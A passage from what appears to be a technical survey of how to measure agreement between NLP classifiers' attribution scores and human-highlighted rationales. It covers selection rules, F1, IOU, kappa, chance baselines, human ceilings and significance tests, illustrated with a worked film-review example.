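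Keeping only a few words makes an explanation quick to read, but it can leave too little to help the reader. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) asked people to guess the sentiment of documents from model-selected rationales of different lengths. The shortest rationales helped them no more than randomly masked text did.

### Using the scores or the output

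A threshold keeps every word that scores above a fixed value, however many there are. Kamp and colleagues report that *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019) counted tokens as important if their attribution was above .1, and object that scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences. For example, with additive scores such as those of Integrated Gradients, if a change of 1 in the output is spread evenly over five words, each scores .2, but if it is spread over fifty, each scores .02 and none passes. The same threshold also means something different for a logit than for a probability. The cut-off of .5 in *Learning to Explain* avoids these problems because that model's scores are probabilities that a token belongs to the rationale, but most attribution scores are not probabilities of this kind.

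Another approach is to ask the classifier how many words matter. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, mask the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a cap $N$. They keep the length at which the output differs most from the output for the full text:

$$k = \underset{1 \le j \le N}{\arg\max}\ \Delta\big(M(x),\, M(x \setminus R_j)\big)$$

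Here $M(x)$ is the classifier's distribution over the classes, $x \setminus R_j$ is the text with its top $j$ words masked, and $\Delta$ measures the difference between two distributions. The main results use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for $\Delta$. Each candidate length needs another run of the classifier, so increasing the length in steps of 2 per cent made the calculation about seven times faster on datasets of long texts.

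This rule tests more than the ranking, because *k* comes from the model and could differ from the number of words people chose. But *k* also depends largely on the cap. If the scores in the film review were exactly additive, masking each additional word with a positive score would lower the output further, so without a cap the rule would select all nine of them. With a cap of 20 per cent of the text, it would select only *unforgettable* and *warm*. Chrysostomou and Aletras used a 20 per cent cap for three of their four datasets and 10 per cent for the other. They designed the rule to make explanations more faithful and did not compare the selected words with human rationales.

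### Empty selections and ties

A threshold may leave no words. Precision is then zero divided by zero, and the score depends on the software's convention. *Learning to Explain* avoids this by keeping the highest-scoring token when none passes the threshold, on the assumption that every prediction has some evidence behind it. A density rule needs a similar minimum, since 10 per cent of a four-word text rounds to zero.

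When the gold rationale is empty, setting *k* to the gold length makes the model's selection empty too, so scoring the pair as perfect agreement would give the model credit for an automatic match. With a fixed *k*, every selected word counts as an error, even though the annotators may only have disagreed about which word to mark. It seems best to exclude texts with empty gold rationales and report how many there were.

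Excluding words with negative scores can also make a selection shorter than *k*. *Learning to Explain* does this for the existing methods, which makes sense when people have marked only evidence for the label. But if a text has five gold words and only three words score positively, the selection contains only three, and precision and recall can differ even under the gold-length rule.

Ties matter when they fall at the cut-off. In the film review, *The*, *the* and *and* all score .01 and share places seven to nine. At *k* = 7, choosing the second *the* gives an F1 of .92 against the union, while either of the others gives .77. *Learning to Explain* takes the earlier word, which is reproducible but favors the start of a text. Kamp and colleagues broke ties at random when they ranked words by the share of annotators who marked them. With three annotators, only four shares are possible, so ties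 are common. Averaging F1 over all ways of breaking a tie would avoid both the bias and the randomness.

### Peaks in the scores

Kamp and colleagues wanted a *k* that adapts to each text and needs no human highlights. They borrowed a rule from methods that detect events in time series. A token is a peak if its score is higher than those of both its neighbors and higher than the average score in the text:

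$$s_i > s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i > s_{i+1}, \qquad s_i > \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_j$$

The explanation consists of the peaks, so it can skip a high-scoring token next to an even higher one and include a lower-scoring token that scores higher than its neighbors.

In the film review, the average max-pooled score is .043, and *but*, *cinematography* and *unforgettable* are peaks. *Plot* also scores higher than both its neighbors, but its score of .04 is just below the average, so it isn't a peak. *Warm* has no neighbor on its right, and the definition doesn't cover that case. If a program treats the missing neighbor as lower, *warm* is a peak and F1 is .86. If the program considers only words with two neighbors, it drops *warm*, the second-highest-scoring word in the review, and F1 is .67. The choice matters less in e-SNLI, where most texts end with a full stop, than in reviews whose last word may be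 the verdict.

Two adjacent words cannot both be peaks, so the rule cannot select a whole phrase such as *great movie*. Annotator C highlighted "but the cinematography is unforgettable", and the rule selects only alternate words from it. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to group words into phrases.

They tested the rule on e-SNLI using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They fine-tuned it with ten random seeds and kept the model whose attribution scores differed least from those of the other nine. This model classified the test pairs with an F1 of .89. They computed attribution scores with six methods: Vanilla Gradient (the gradient alone), Integrated Gradients, a version of each multiplied by the input, LIME, and Partition SHAP, a variant of SHAP that works through nested groups of tokens.

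To compare the methods, they introduced a measure called agreement@k. For $m$ methods, let $T_j$ be the set of tokens that method $j$ selects. The relevance $r_i$ of token $i$ is the share of methods that select it, and agreement is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selects:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\,[\,i \in T_j\,], \qquad \text{agreement@}k = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i\,[\,r_i > 0\,]}$$

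The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. Leaving out tokens that no method selects prevents agreement about unimportant words from inflating the score. For example, sum-pooling and max-pooling both put *unforgettable* and *warm* in the top three words of the film review, but the third word is *cinematography* for sum-pooling and *but* for max-pooling. The relevances of these four words are 1, 1, .5 and .5, so agreement is .75.

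For two selections, agreement@k equals $(1 + \text{IOU})/2$, where IOU is intersection over union. Two selections with no words in common therefore score .5 rather than 0, and a difference of .01 in agreement corresponds to a difference of .02 in IOU.

When *k* was the same for every text, agreement generally rose as *k* grew, and the perturbation-based methods needed fewer tokens than the gradient-based ones to reflect what people had highlighted. The peak rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, compared with 4 for people. The Integrated Gradients average is nearly twice the human one, although Kamp and colleagues describe both methods' averages as close to human preferences.

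The rule mainly helped Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, the two methods that had agreed least with the others. The table gives the gain in their agreement with other methods when Kamp and colleagues replaced a fixed *k* with peaks:

| Fixed *k* replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | +.10 | +.08 | +.05 | +.02 | +.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | +.01 | +.04 | +.02 | +.01 | +.00 |

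The gains are largest when the rule replaces a *k* of 1 or 2, which few researchers would choose for texts where people mark four words. At *k* = 4, the gains are tiny and could come from selecting more tokens, since the rule selects about seven for Integrated Gradients. Above *k* = 5, there is no gain. The figures also measure agreement between methods, so they don't show that peaks match human rationales better.

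### Why attribution methods choose different words

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) kept the experimental setup from their study a year earlier and asked which kinds of words each method selects. In one example about shipyard workers, no two methods chose the same four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one method's top four. Yet most methods chose at least one token from each of the verb phrases *are standing* and *are unloading*.

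Kamp and colleagues' explanation is that methods point to the same phrase but select different classes of words within it. At *k* = 4, about a tenth of the tokens selected by Gradient×Input and both versions of Integrated Gradients were punctuation marks. The classifier is unlikely to rely on these, because nearly every sentence ends with a full stop. They suggest that these methods may find the approximate location of the evidence rather than the exact token. Vanilla Gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP selected classes of words more like those people highlighted. When human highlights were included in this second group, 25 of 36 statistical tests between the two groups found a significant difference, and no test within a group did.

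The clearest case is a two-word noun phrase, such as *a lady*. Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 such phrases that several methods had all identified. Vanilla Gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those Gradient×Input selected the determiner. A token-by-token comparison would therefore often show no overlap between the two methods within a phrase that both had identified.

Kamp and colleagues used a parser to divide each text into short phrases, or spans, and counted a span as selected if a method chose at least one of its tokens. With the peak rule, average agreement between methods was .61 for tokens and .69 for spans. They calculated that random selections would score .54 and .57, so the advantage over chance was .07 for tokens and .12 for spans.

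However, those random selections assumed four tokens per text, and the peak rule selects more. A fairer test in the same paper shuffles each method's scores within the text, applies the peak rule to the shuffled scores, and measures agreement with the original selection. Averaged over the six methods, this baseline is .58 for tokens and .66 for spans. Agreement between methods exceeds it by about .03 in both cases, so moving to spans seems to make agreement easier without revealing much hidden consensus. The two methods that had gained most from the peak rule did worst in this test. Integrated Gradients agreed with every other method less than its shuffled baseline, and Gradient×Input's agreement was below its baseline with at least one method and barely above it at best.

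According to the paper, the problem is the threshold, which lets in too many peaks when a method gives negative scores. The revised rule still requires a peak to be higher than its neighbors, but compares it with the average of the positive scores only. This reduced the average number of tokens kept from 7.3 to 3.5 for Integrated Gradients and from 6.8 to 3.5 for Gradient×Input. Vanilla Gradient stayed at 4.6 because its scores are never negative. With the new threshold, all six methods agreed with each other more than with their own shuffled scores.

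Both thresholds select the same words in the film review, but the old one only narrowly excludes *plot*. If *drags* had scored −.29 instead of −.25, the average would have fallen to .039 and *plot* would have become a peak. The old rule would then have added *plot* to the evidence for the label only because *drags* counted more strongly against it. The revised rule leaves *plot* out in either case, because the average of the positive scores stays at .076.

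The revised rule gives a sensible *k* without human data, at least on average, but it is less clear whether it selects more words in texts where people marked more. The number of words people marked had a standard deviation of 3, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the number of peaks. Comparing spans instead of tokens didn't noticeably raise agreement with people, and it is too lenient for some tasks. In a review that calls something *a dull film*, a method that selected *film* would get the same credit as one that selected *dull*.

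More recent papers such as *Learning to Explain* and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* still use the dataset average or the gold length. Whichever rule a study uses, it can report F1 for a range of *k* with almost no extra computation, because only the cut-off changes. Readers could then see whether one method has a higher F1 than another at every length or only at the chosen one.

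## Measuring the overlap and setting it against chance

With max-pooling and *k* = 3, the model's rationale for the film review is *unforgettable*, *warm* and *but*. The majority vote gives *cinematography*, *unforgettable* and *warm*, so the two sets share two words. Researchers can score such an overlap in many ways, and for this sentence the scores range from 0 to 1 depending on the method.

### Comparing two sets of words

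As before, $k$ is the number of words that the model selects, $g$ the number of gold words, and $h$ the number in both. Token F1 and intersection over union (IOU) are

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{k+g}, \qquad \text{IOU} = \frac{h}{k+g-h}$$

The film review has an F1 of 4/6, or .67, and an IOU of 2/4, or .50. For a single text, the two scores always rank selections in the same order.

IOU-F1 is less clear, because papers use the name for several different calculations. DeYoung and colleagues borrowed IOU from computer vision and applied it to spans, which are unbroken runs of words. They count a predicted span as a match if its IOU with any gold span is more than .5, then calculate F1 from the matches. They allow partial matches because one extra token ruins an exact match but seldom changes the meaning. Jakobsen and colleagues instead compare all the selected words in a text with all the gold words.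 A text scores 1 if its IOU is at least .5 and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of texts that pass and not really an F1 score. The version in the appendix of *Disagreeing Rationales* is the same as token F1.

| Calculation | IOU-F1 for the film review |
|---|---|
| Spans, IOU above .5 | .67 |
| Whole text, IOU at least .5 | 1 |
| Whole text, IOU above .5 | 0 |
| 2·IOU/(1 + IOU) | .67 |

The span version gives .67 because none of the selected or gold words are adjacent, so each word is its own span, and two of the three match.

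The two whole-text versions give opposite results because the IOU is exactly .5. This happens whenever *k* equals the gold length and two thirds of the selected words are gold, so it is common in short texts. Whether an IOU of exactly .5 passes also affects how easy the test is to pass by chance. Three words picked at random from the film review have an IOU of at least .5 about 18 per cent of the time, but above .5 less than 1 per cent of the time.

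Span matching gives scattered selections low scores. If annotator C's five-word phrase were the gold rationale, *but* and *unforgettable* would each have an IOU of .2 with it. Neither would match, so IOU-F1 would be 0 even though token F1 is .50. In the ERASER benchmark, one model trained without human rationales to select words had a token F1 of .322 on movie reviews and an IOU-F1 of .012.

### Averaging over texts or adding up the counts

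Papers differ in how they calculate one F1 score for a whole dataset. Jakobsen and colleagues calculate F1 for each text and take the average. *Learning to Explain* adds up the correct, wrong and missed words across all texts and calculates F1 once from the totals. ferret, an open-source toolkit for comparing explanation methods, computes both, following ERASER's code.

Averaging the F1 scores of individual texts can give a very different result from adding up their counts and computing a single F1. Suppose a second text has 100 words, 20 of them gold, and the model selects 20 words and gets 5 right. Its F1 is .25, and averaging that with the film review's F1 gives .46. Adding up the counts from both texts gives 7 correct words, 23 selected and 23 gold, for an F1 of .30. Averaging gives every text the same weight, while adding up the counts gives more weight to texts with long rationales.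 Averaging suits most comparisons with people, since each text stands for one decision by the classifier.

### Comparing a whole ranking

Average precision needs no *k*. If $P_r$ and $R_r$ are the precision and recall of the top $r$ words, it is

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{r=1}^{n} (R_r - R_{r-1})\,P_r$$

Recall rises only when the next word in the ranking is gold, so this is the average of the precisions at the gold words. In the film review, the gold words are first, second and fourth in the ranking. The precisions there are 1, 1 and 3/4, and average precision is .92. The mean over $N$ texts is called mean average precision (MAP):

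$$\text{MAP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{AP}_i$$

Zaman and Belinkov used MAP for their results on e-SNLI.

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) comes from plotting precision against recall at every cut-off. Average precision estimates that area by treating the curve as a series of steps. Joining the points with straight lines gives .90 for the film review instead of .92. The gap is usually small in long texts, but researchers working with short texts should report which calculation they used.

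Recall at *k* is $h/g$, the fraction of gold words that appear in the top *k*. It does not penalize wrong words, so it never falls as *k* grows, and it cannot reach 1 if *k* is smaller than the gold length.

Some papers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen gold word ranks above a randomly chosen non-gold word. The film review has 21 pairs of a gold and a non-gold word, and only one pair, *but* and *cinematography*, is in the wrong order, so its ROC AUC is .95. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) warn in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* that this measure can look optimistic when few words are gold. For example, if a 100-word text has three gold words, ranked eighth, ninth and tenth, ROC AUC is .93 even though none of the top seven words is gold, while average precision is only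 .22.

### What random selection would score

An F1 of .67 means little without knowing how high a random selection would score. If the model picks $k$ of the $n$ words at random, each has a probability of $g/n$ of being gold, so the expected overlap is $kg/n$. Putting this in place of $h$ gives the expected F1:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{2kg}{n(k+g)}$$

When $k = g$, this is $g/n$, the rationale density of the text. For the film review, it is .30.

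Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected from two independent selections of the same sizes:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_o = \frac{n-k-g+2h}{n}, \qquad p_e = \frac{kg + (n-k)(n-g)}{n^2}$$

Unlike F1, kappa counts a word that both sides leave out as an agreement. In the film review, the model and the gold rationale agree on eight of the ten words, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is .80. The agreement expected by chance is .3 × .3 for both selecting a word plus .7 × .7 for both leaving it out, or .58. Kappa is therefore (.80 − .58)/(1 − .58), or .52.

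Substituting the formulas for $p_o$ and $p_e$ shows that kappa is F1 rescaled so that random selection scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{2(nh-kg)}{n(k+g)-2kg} = \frac{F_1 - F_{\text{chance}}}{1 - F_{\text{chance}}}$$

With $k = g$, this becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{F_1 - g/n}{1 - g/n}$$

Readers can estimate kappa from a published F1 score if they know what share of the words people marked. An F1 of .50 corresponds to a kappa of .44 where people marked 10 per cent of the words, but only .17 where they marked 40 per cent. Ranking datasets by raw F1 can therefore put them in the wrong order. Brandl and Eberle (2024) chose kappa for this reason in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, which compares human highlights with words that language models named as their own reasons, on texts ranging from one-sentence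 reviews to long news articles.

Selecting too many words can also raise F1, but kappa corrects for this. Highlighting all ten words of the film review gives an F1 of .46, well above the .30 expected from highlighting three words at random, but a kappa of 0.

It is best to calculate kappa for each text and then average, as Brandl and Eberle do. Suppose two ten-word texts have one and six gold words, and a program randomly picks one word from the first and six from the second. The expected overlap is .1 + 3.6 = 3.7 of the 7 gold words, for an F1 of .53. Only 35% of the twenty words are gold, so a kappa based on the totals would be about .27, although the program uses no information except how many words to pick. Its expected kappa within each text is 0.

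### Random baselines in published results

A study can also measure the chance level by scoring random selections, but these need to be the same length as the selections they are compared with. The random baseline in *Learning to Explain* marks each token with a probability equal to the share of important tokens in the training data. The paper lists the baseline's F1 as .387 on CoLA and .293 on HateXplain, but has probably swapped the two. The F1 of .293 comes with a recall of .83, and the baseline's recall should be close to the share of tokens it marks. HateXplain's rationales average 9 tokens and its posts 23, so the share there should be nearer .39, which matches the recall of .385 listed with the F1 of .387.

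If so, nine of the twelve existing attribution methods scored below random selection on HateXplain. Several of them scored low because they selected the wrong number of words, rather than because they ranked words badly. Raw attention selected too few words and had an F1 of only .362, but its precision was 54 per cent, well above the random baseline's 39 per cent. SHAP's precision was 38 per cent, so the words it selected were no better than random ones.

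Ranking measures also have chance levels. For ROC AUC, chance is .5 in any text, and some explanations score lower. When Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on SST-2 in the ordinary way, its top-layer attention weights had a ROC AUC of .356, which means gold words usually ranked below the others.

For average precision, the chance level is often said to be the density, but in short texts it is higher. Averaging over all possible rankings gives

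$$\text{AP}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{g-1}{n-1} + \frac{n-g}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

For the film review, this is .45 rather than .30. The second term shrinks as texts get longer, which fits the results DeYoung and colleagues got from random rankings. The clinical trial reports in their data average almost 4,800 tokens, and the random AUPRC of .014 matches the density of 1.3 to 1.4 per cent. In e-SNLI, where documents average 16 tokens, the random AUPRC was .357, although the density is only about 26 per cent. The formula gives .37 for a 16-word text with four gold words. Some published scores look weaker beside random scores this high, such as the MAP of .395 that Zaman and Belinkov report for Gradient×Input with a signed mean on e-SNLI. That comparison is rough because the two studies prepared the texts differently.

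Short texts do not fully explain CoS-E's random AUPRC of .594. For the dataset's density of 27 per cent and average text length, the formula gives only about .35. The published AUPRC and density may be based on different sets of tokens.

Span-level measures have a much lower chance level than token-level ones. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, random selections as long as the human rationale scored a token F1 of .222 but a span-level IOU-F1 of .003, because scattered words seldom cover a span. A span-level score of .10 may therefore be further above chance than a token F1 of .30. Where no simple formula gives the chance level, a researcher can estimate it by shuffling the attribution scores within each text many times and applying the measure to the results.

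Even a score well above chance may not be impressive, because picking words uniformly at random is a poor strategy. Suppose a program skips function words such as *the*, *but* and *is*, and picks three of the remaining five words in the film review at random. Its expected F1 is .60, against .67 for the classifier's explanation. Kappa is zero at an F1 of .30 in both cases, so the program's expected kappa is .43, even though it doesn't use the classifier. A useful comparison would therefore include a baseline that avoids words people rarely highlight, as well as a random one.

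### How the merging rule changes the score

The table compares the film review's F1 under each merging rule with chance, again with *k* equal to the gold length. The last column gives the probability that a random selection of that length would score at least as high.

| Merging rule | Gold words | F1 | Chance level | Kappa | Random selection does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1 | 1.00 | .10 | 1.00 | .10 |
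| Majority vote | 3 | .67 | .30 | .52 | .18 |
| Union | 6 | .83 | .60 | .58 | .12 |

The union's F1 is .17 higher than the majority vote's, but most of that difference comes from the union's higher chance level. Correcting for chance reduces the gap to .06.

Correcting for chance does not make the three rules equivalent. The intersection still gives a perfect score, but that score depends on a single word, which a random choice would find one time in ten. With one gold word in a ten-word text, kappa can only be 1 or −.11, so the average over a dataset of such texts would vary more from sample to sample. The task also changes with the rule, from finding the one word that everybody marked to finding every word that anybody marked. Even kappa is therefore not comparable between a study that used the union and one that used the intersection.

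### The human ceiling

Chance gives a lower reference point for a score. Researchers often use agreement between annotators as the upper one, reasoning that a model is unlikely to match annotators better than they match each other. The measured agreement depends on what each annotator is compared with.

In the film review, annotators A, B and C have F1 scores of 1.00, .80 and .50 against the majority vote, an average of .77, but each of them helped decide that vote. Compared in pairs, they score .80, .50 and .29, an average of .53. The model's F1 against the majority is .67, so a paper could describe the same explanation as worse or better than human, depending on which average it used.

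The fairest comparison gives the model and the annotators the same task. The model's average agreement with the three individual annotators is .66, while the annotators' average agreement with each other is .53. The model can score higher because averaging over annotators rewards a good compromise between them, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading name for agreement between pairs of annotators.

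With four or more annotators, a researcher can also leave out one person at a time, merge the others' highlights, and score both that person and the model against the merged highlights. Jakobsen and colleagues used a simpler method that also avoids scoring people against their own highlights. For each text, they compared one group's highlights with those of another group drawn at random, and repeated the draw with 20 random seeds.

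DeYoung and colleagues published a widely used table of human agreement for ERASER:

| Dataset | Kappa | F1 | Precision | Recall | Annotators per text | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | .618 | .617 | .647 | .726 | 3 | 199 |
| Movie Reviews | .712 | .799 | .693 | .989 | 2 | 96 |
| FEVER | .854 | .871 | .931 | .855 | 2 | 24 |
| MultiRC | .728 | .749 | .695 | .910 | 2 | 99 |
| CoS-E | .619 | .654 | .626 | .792 | 2 | 100 |
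| e-SNLI | .743 | .799 | .812 | .853 | 3 | 9,807 |

*ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models* describes agreement between annotators as substantial or better on every dataset, but the figures are not all comparable. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, they compare each annotator with a majority that includes that annotator. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team annotated some texts again, and the figures compare their highlights with the existing ones. FEVER's kappa of .854 comes from only 24 texts. Its rationales are also whole sentences averaging about 30 tokens, so agreement on one sentence counts as agreement on about 30 tokens.

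Agreement scores can rise a great deal when annotators are compared with a reference that includes their own marks. Suppose three annotators each mark a quarter of the words at random. Compared with each other, they have an expected F1 of .25 and a kappa of about 0. Compared with their own majority vote, they have an F1 of about .54 and a kappa of about .43, because each person's marks count toward the vote. The density in e-SNLI is close to a quarter, so its kappa of .743 should be compared with a chance level of roughly .43 rather than 0.

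In the Movie Reviews row, the "majority" of two annotators was almost certainly the intersection of their highlights. The standard deviation of recall helps to check this. Recall against an intersection is 1 in every text where the two annotators share at least one word. If one of the 96 texts had an empty intersection and scored 0, the mean recall would be .990 and its standard deviation .102. The published figures are .989 and .102. The published F1 also fits reasonably well. A single text with a recall of 1 and a precision of .693 would have an F1 of .82, and averaging over texts with uneven precision lowers this toward .80.

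The two annotators therefore agreed with each other less than the table suggests. If they marked $a$ and $b$ words, with $h$ in common, their precisions against the intersection are $h/a$ and $h/b$. Their F1 against each other is $2h/(a+b)$, the harmonic mean of those precisions, so it cannot exceed their average. This puts the F1 between the two people at about .69 at most, not .80. A model that reached .70 against a single new annotator would match them, although it would look well below human level in the published table.

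Agreement between pairs of annotators can also understate how well a person would match the merged highlights of several people. On Climate-Fever, a dataset of claims about climate change with evidence from Wikipedia, Brandl and Eberle report an average kappa of .36 between pairs of annotators. Their best language model reached .24 against the merged highlights of three people. Merging removes some individual quirks, so a fourth person might well score higher than .36 against the same reference, and the model may trail human performance by more than .12. The two kappas also cover somewhat different material, since the model's figure includes only the evidence statements that it classified correctly.

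### Is one method better than another?

Papers often compare methods by giving a confidence interval for each one's average F1 and checking whether the intervals overlap. On SST-2, for example, *Learning to Explain* reports .398 ± .024 for its trained model and .350 ± .030 for the best existing methods. These intervals overlap slightly, but that does not settle whether the difference is real. Both methods explain the same texts, and a text with confusing highlights tends to lower both scores. Subtracting one score from the other on each text removes this shared variation.

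The better approach is to calculate the difference $d_i$ between the two F1 scores for each text, and then an interval for the average difference $\bar d$. With $N$ texts and a standard deviation $s_d$ of the differences, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If both standard deviations are .30 and the correlation is .7, the difference of .03 has an interval from .007 to .053, which excludes zero. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would give an interval from −.012 to .072, which includes zero, so the result would seem inconclusive.

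This formula needs a score for each text. If F1 comes from counts added up over the dataset, the bootstrap works instead:

1. Draw 400 texts at random from the 400, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate F1 for both methods on that same sample, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences is the interval.

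Resampling has to draw whole texts rather than single words, because words in the same text are not independent. If each annotator marked several texts, as in the data of Jakobsen and colleagues, the texts are not independent either. Resampling annotators, each with all of their texts, would then give an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

An interval also covers only the kind of variation that the researcher resampled. Brandl and Eberle show error bars for three random seeds, which indicate how much the results change between runs but not how much they would change on other texts. Resampling texts leaves out the variation between classifiers that differ only in their random seed, so a claim about an attribution method in general needs several fine-tuned classifiers as well as many texts.

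Comparing many methods also makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. Twelve methods make 66 pairs, and if no two methods differed, about three of the 95 per cent intervals would be expected to exclude zero. A study can reduce this risk by choosing a few comparisons in advance, or by using wider intervals when it tests every pair.

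## How well classifiers' attributions have matched people

Attribution scores have usually matched people's highlights better than chance but far from perfectly. Studies disagree much more about which attribution method matches best, and some of the reversals in their rankings come from steps such as how they treat negative scores.

### Sentiment and eye-tracking

Eberle and colleagues tested the claim that people explain a decision by contrasting it with an alternative. They fine-tuned small, base and large versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, and explained the models' predictions with LRP, Gradient×Input and the gradient norm. They used four English datasets: film reviews (SST-2), reviews of products and services (DynaSent), biographies of medical workers (BIOS) and encyclopedia entries on animals (DBpedia Animals). The animal texts have no human highlights, so the team used them only to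 compare the models' explanations with each other.

On the two sentiment datasets, Eberle and colleagues tested only the base version of RoBERTa with LRP, using highlights that Jakobsen and colleagues had collected. Cohen's kappa was .46 on SST-2 and .41 on DynaSent. If the merged highlights cover about 30 per cent of the words, as individual annotators' highlights did, these kappas correspond to a token F1 of about .6, about twice the average of .29 that Jakobsen and colleagues found with 16 models. Jakobsen and colleagues scored one person's highlights at a time and averaged LRP with attention rollout, which may have lowered their figure. Eberle and colleagues don't discuss the gap.

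The SST-2 sentences also appear in ZuCo, a dataset of eye movements from native English speakers reading film reviews. Eberle and colleagues kept the words with the highest gaze values, as many as people had highlighted, and compared all three selections:

| Comparison on SST-2 | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Highlights and model | .46 |
| Highlights and gaze | .31 |
| Gaze and model | .26 |

The model's explanation matched the highlights better than gaze did, but gaze and highlights measure different things. Readers look longer at long or unfamiliar words whether or not those words support the label, while annotators choose their highlights after deciding on a label. Gaze is therefore a poor substitute for highlights in identifying which words are evidence for the label.

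### Contrastive rationales

For 100 of the biographies, annotators marked the words that explained why the person was, for example, a nurse, or why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Three people answered each version of the question. The contrastive rationales averaged 4 words, compared with 8 for the others. In one surgeon's biography, annotators marked *medical degree* only when the question named no alternative, which makes sense because other doctors have medical degrees too.

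The form of the question may not fully explain the difference in length. The contrastive instructions asked annotators to imagine convincing someone, and to leave out words that fitted the rival occupation. These annotators also had to pass a trial on five easy texts, which excluded people whose agreement with the others was below a kappa of .5. Annotators who answered the ordinary question had no such trial, so the contrastive group may have been more careful.

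Agreement between the two sets of highlights ranged from .40 for physicians to .73 for dentists, similar to the agreement among people who answered the same question. The models' ordinary and contrastive explanations matched both sets about equally well, with overall differences of at most .06. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain by contrast. However, they set *k* to the length of each human rationale, so this comparison could not show whether the models' contrastive explanations were more concentrated too. A separate measure of how widely the scores were spread differed little between the two kinds of explanation, except for T5.

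The effect of the contrast on a model's scores depended on the number of classes and the model. In the sentiment tasks, ordinary and contrastive selections agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of .99, because evidence for one of two classes is also evidence against the other. With five occupations, the rank correlation between the two kinds of scores was .88 to .93 for RoBERTa, .74 to .78 for GPT-2 and .38 to .62 for T5. T5 generates its answer as text, so an ordinary explanation of its output may include words that favor any medical occupation. Subtracting the logit of the contrasting occupation removes much of this shared evidence.

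The occupation mattered more than the form of the question. *Dental* or *surgery* appeared in every annotated biography of a dentist or surgeon, and annotators always marked it. *Nursing* appeared in 59 per cent of the nurses' biographies, and annotators always marked it too. The best clues for physicians were the generic words *medical* and *medicine*, which appeared in half of the biographies. Annotators marked them in 60 to 70 per cent of those.

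Models had the same difficulty. The large RoBERTa model had an F1 of .98 on dentists and .80 on physicians, and the models' explanations agreed with people much less on physicians. On dentists, even a program that searched for *dental* would agree fairly well with people, so an average over all five occupations depends heavily on how many texts contain an obvious keyword.

### Gendered words

The models' explanations also included words that people left out. They gave more weight to verbs, which hardly appeared in the human rationales. A more worrying difference concerned gender. Eberle and colleagues counted how many of the five highest-scoring words in each explanation were in a lexicon of gendered words. Such words were most common for nurses and surgeons, the two occupations with the largest gender imbalance. In the dataset, 85 per cent of surgeons are men and 91 per cent of nurses are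 apparently women, though the paper prints "female surgeons" for the second figure.

GPT-2's attributions included the most gendered words, particularly with LRP. Eberle and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain its lower agreement with people. The annotators marked no gendered words. Their instructions told them to choose words related to the occupation, so they would probably have skipped *she* even if they had known how many of the nurses were women. But *she* helps predict the label in this dataset. If the attribution scores are right, the disagreement reveals a shortcut that a user of the classifier would want to know about.

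### Three studies with different winners

Eberle and colleagues compared only LRP with the highlights, so their results don't rank attribution methods. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared six methods on three tasks. They used BERT and two older kinds of network, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent one (LSTM), and trained each five times. These are some of their mean average precision scores for BERT:

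| Attribution method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input, L2 norm | .624 | .193 | .774 |
| Shapley value sampling | .511 | .168 | .716 |
| LIME | .465 | .127 | .745 |
| Gradient×Input, mean | .356 | .118 | .620 |
| Random ranking | .297 | .079 | .573 |

The tweets have the highest scores mainly because people marked about half of the words in them. If the scores are rescaled so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, the best method scores about .47 on both e-SNLI and the tweets. On the film reviews, which average 835 tokens, it scores only .12.

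Gradient-based methods with the L2 norm also matched people best in most tests of the older networks, but some of that agreement depended little on what the networks had learned. On the film reviews, Gradient×Input with the L2 norm scored .110 for the trained LSTM and .107 for one with random weights.

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT models to detect misogyny in English and Italian tweets. They found plain gradients and Integrated Gradients inconsistent, and recommend SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion, which measures the effect of removing a word while varying the words around it.

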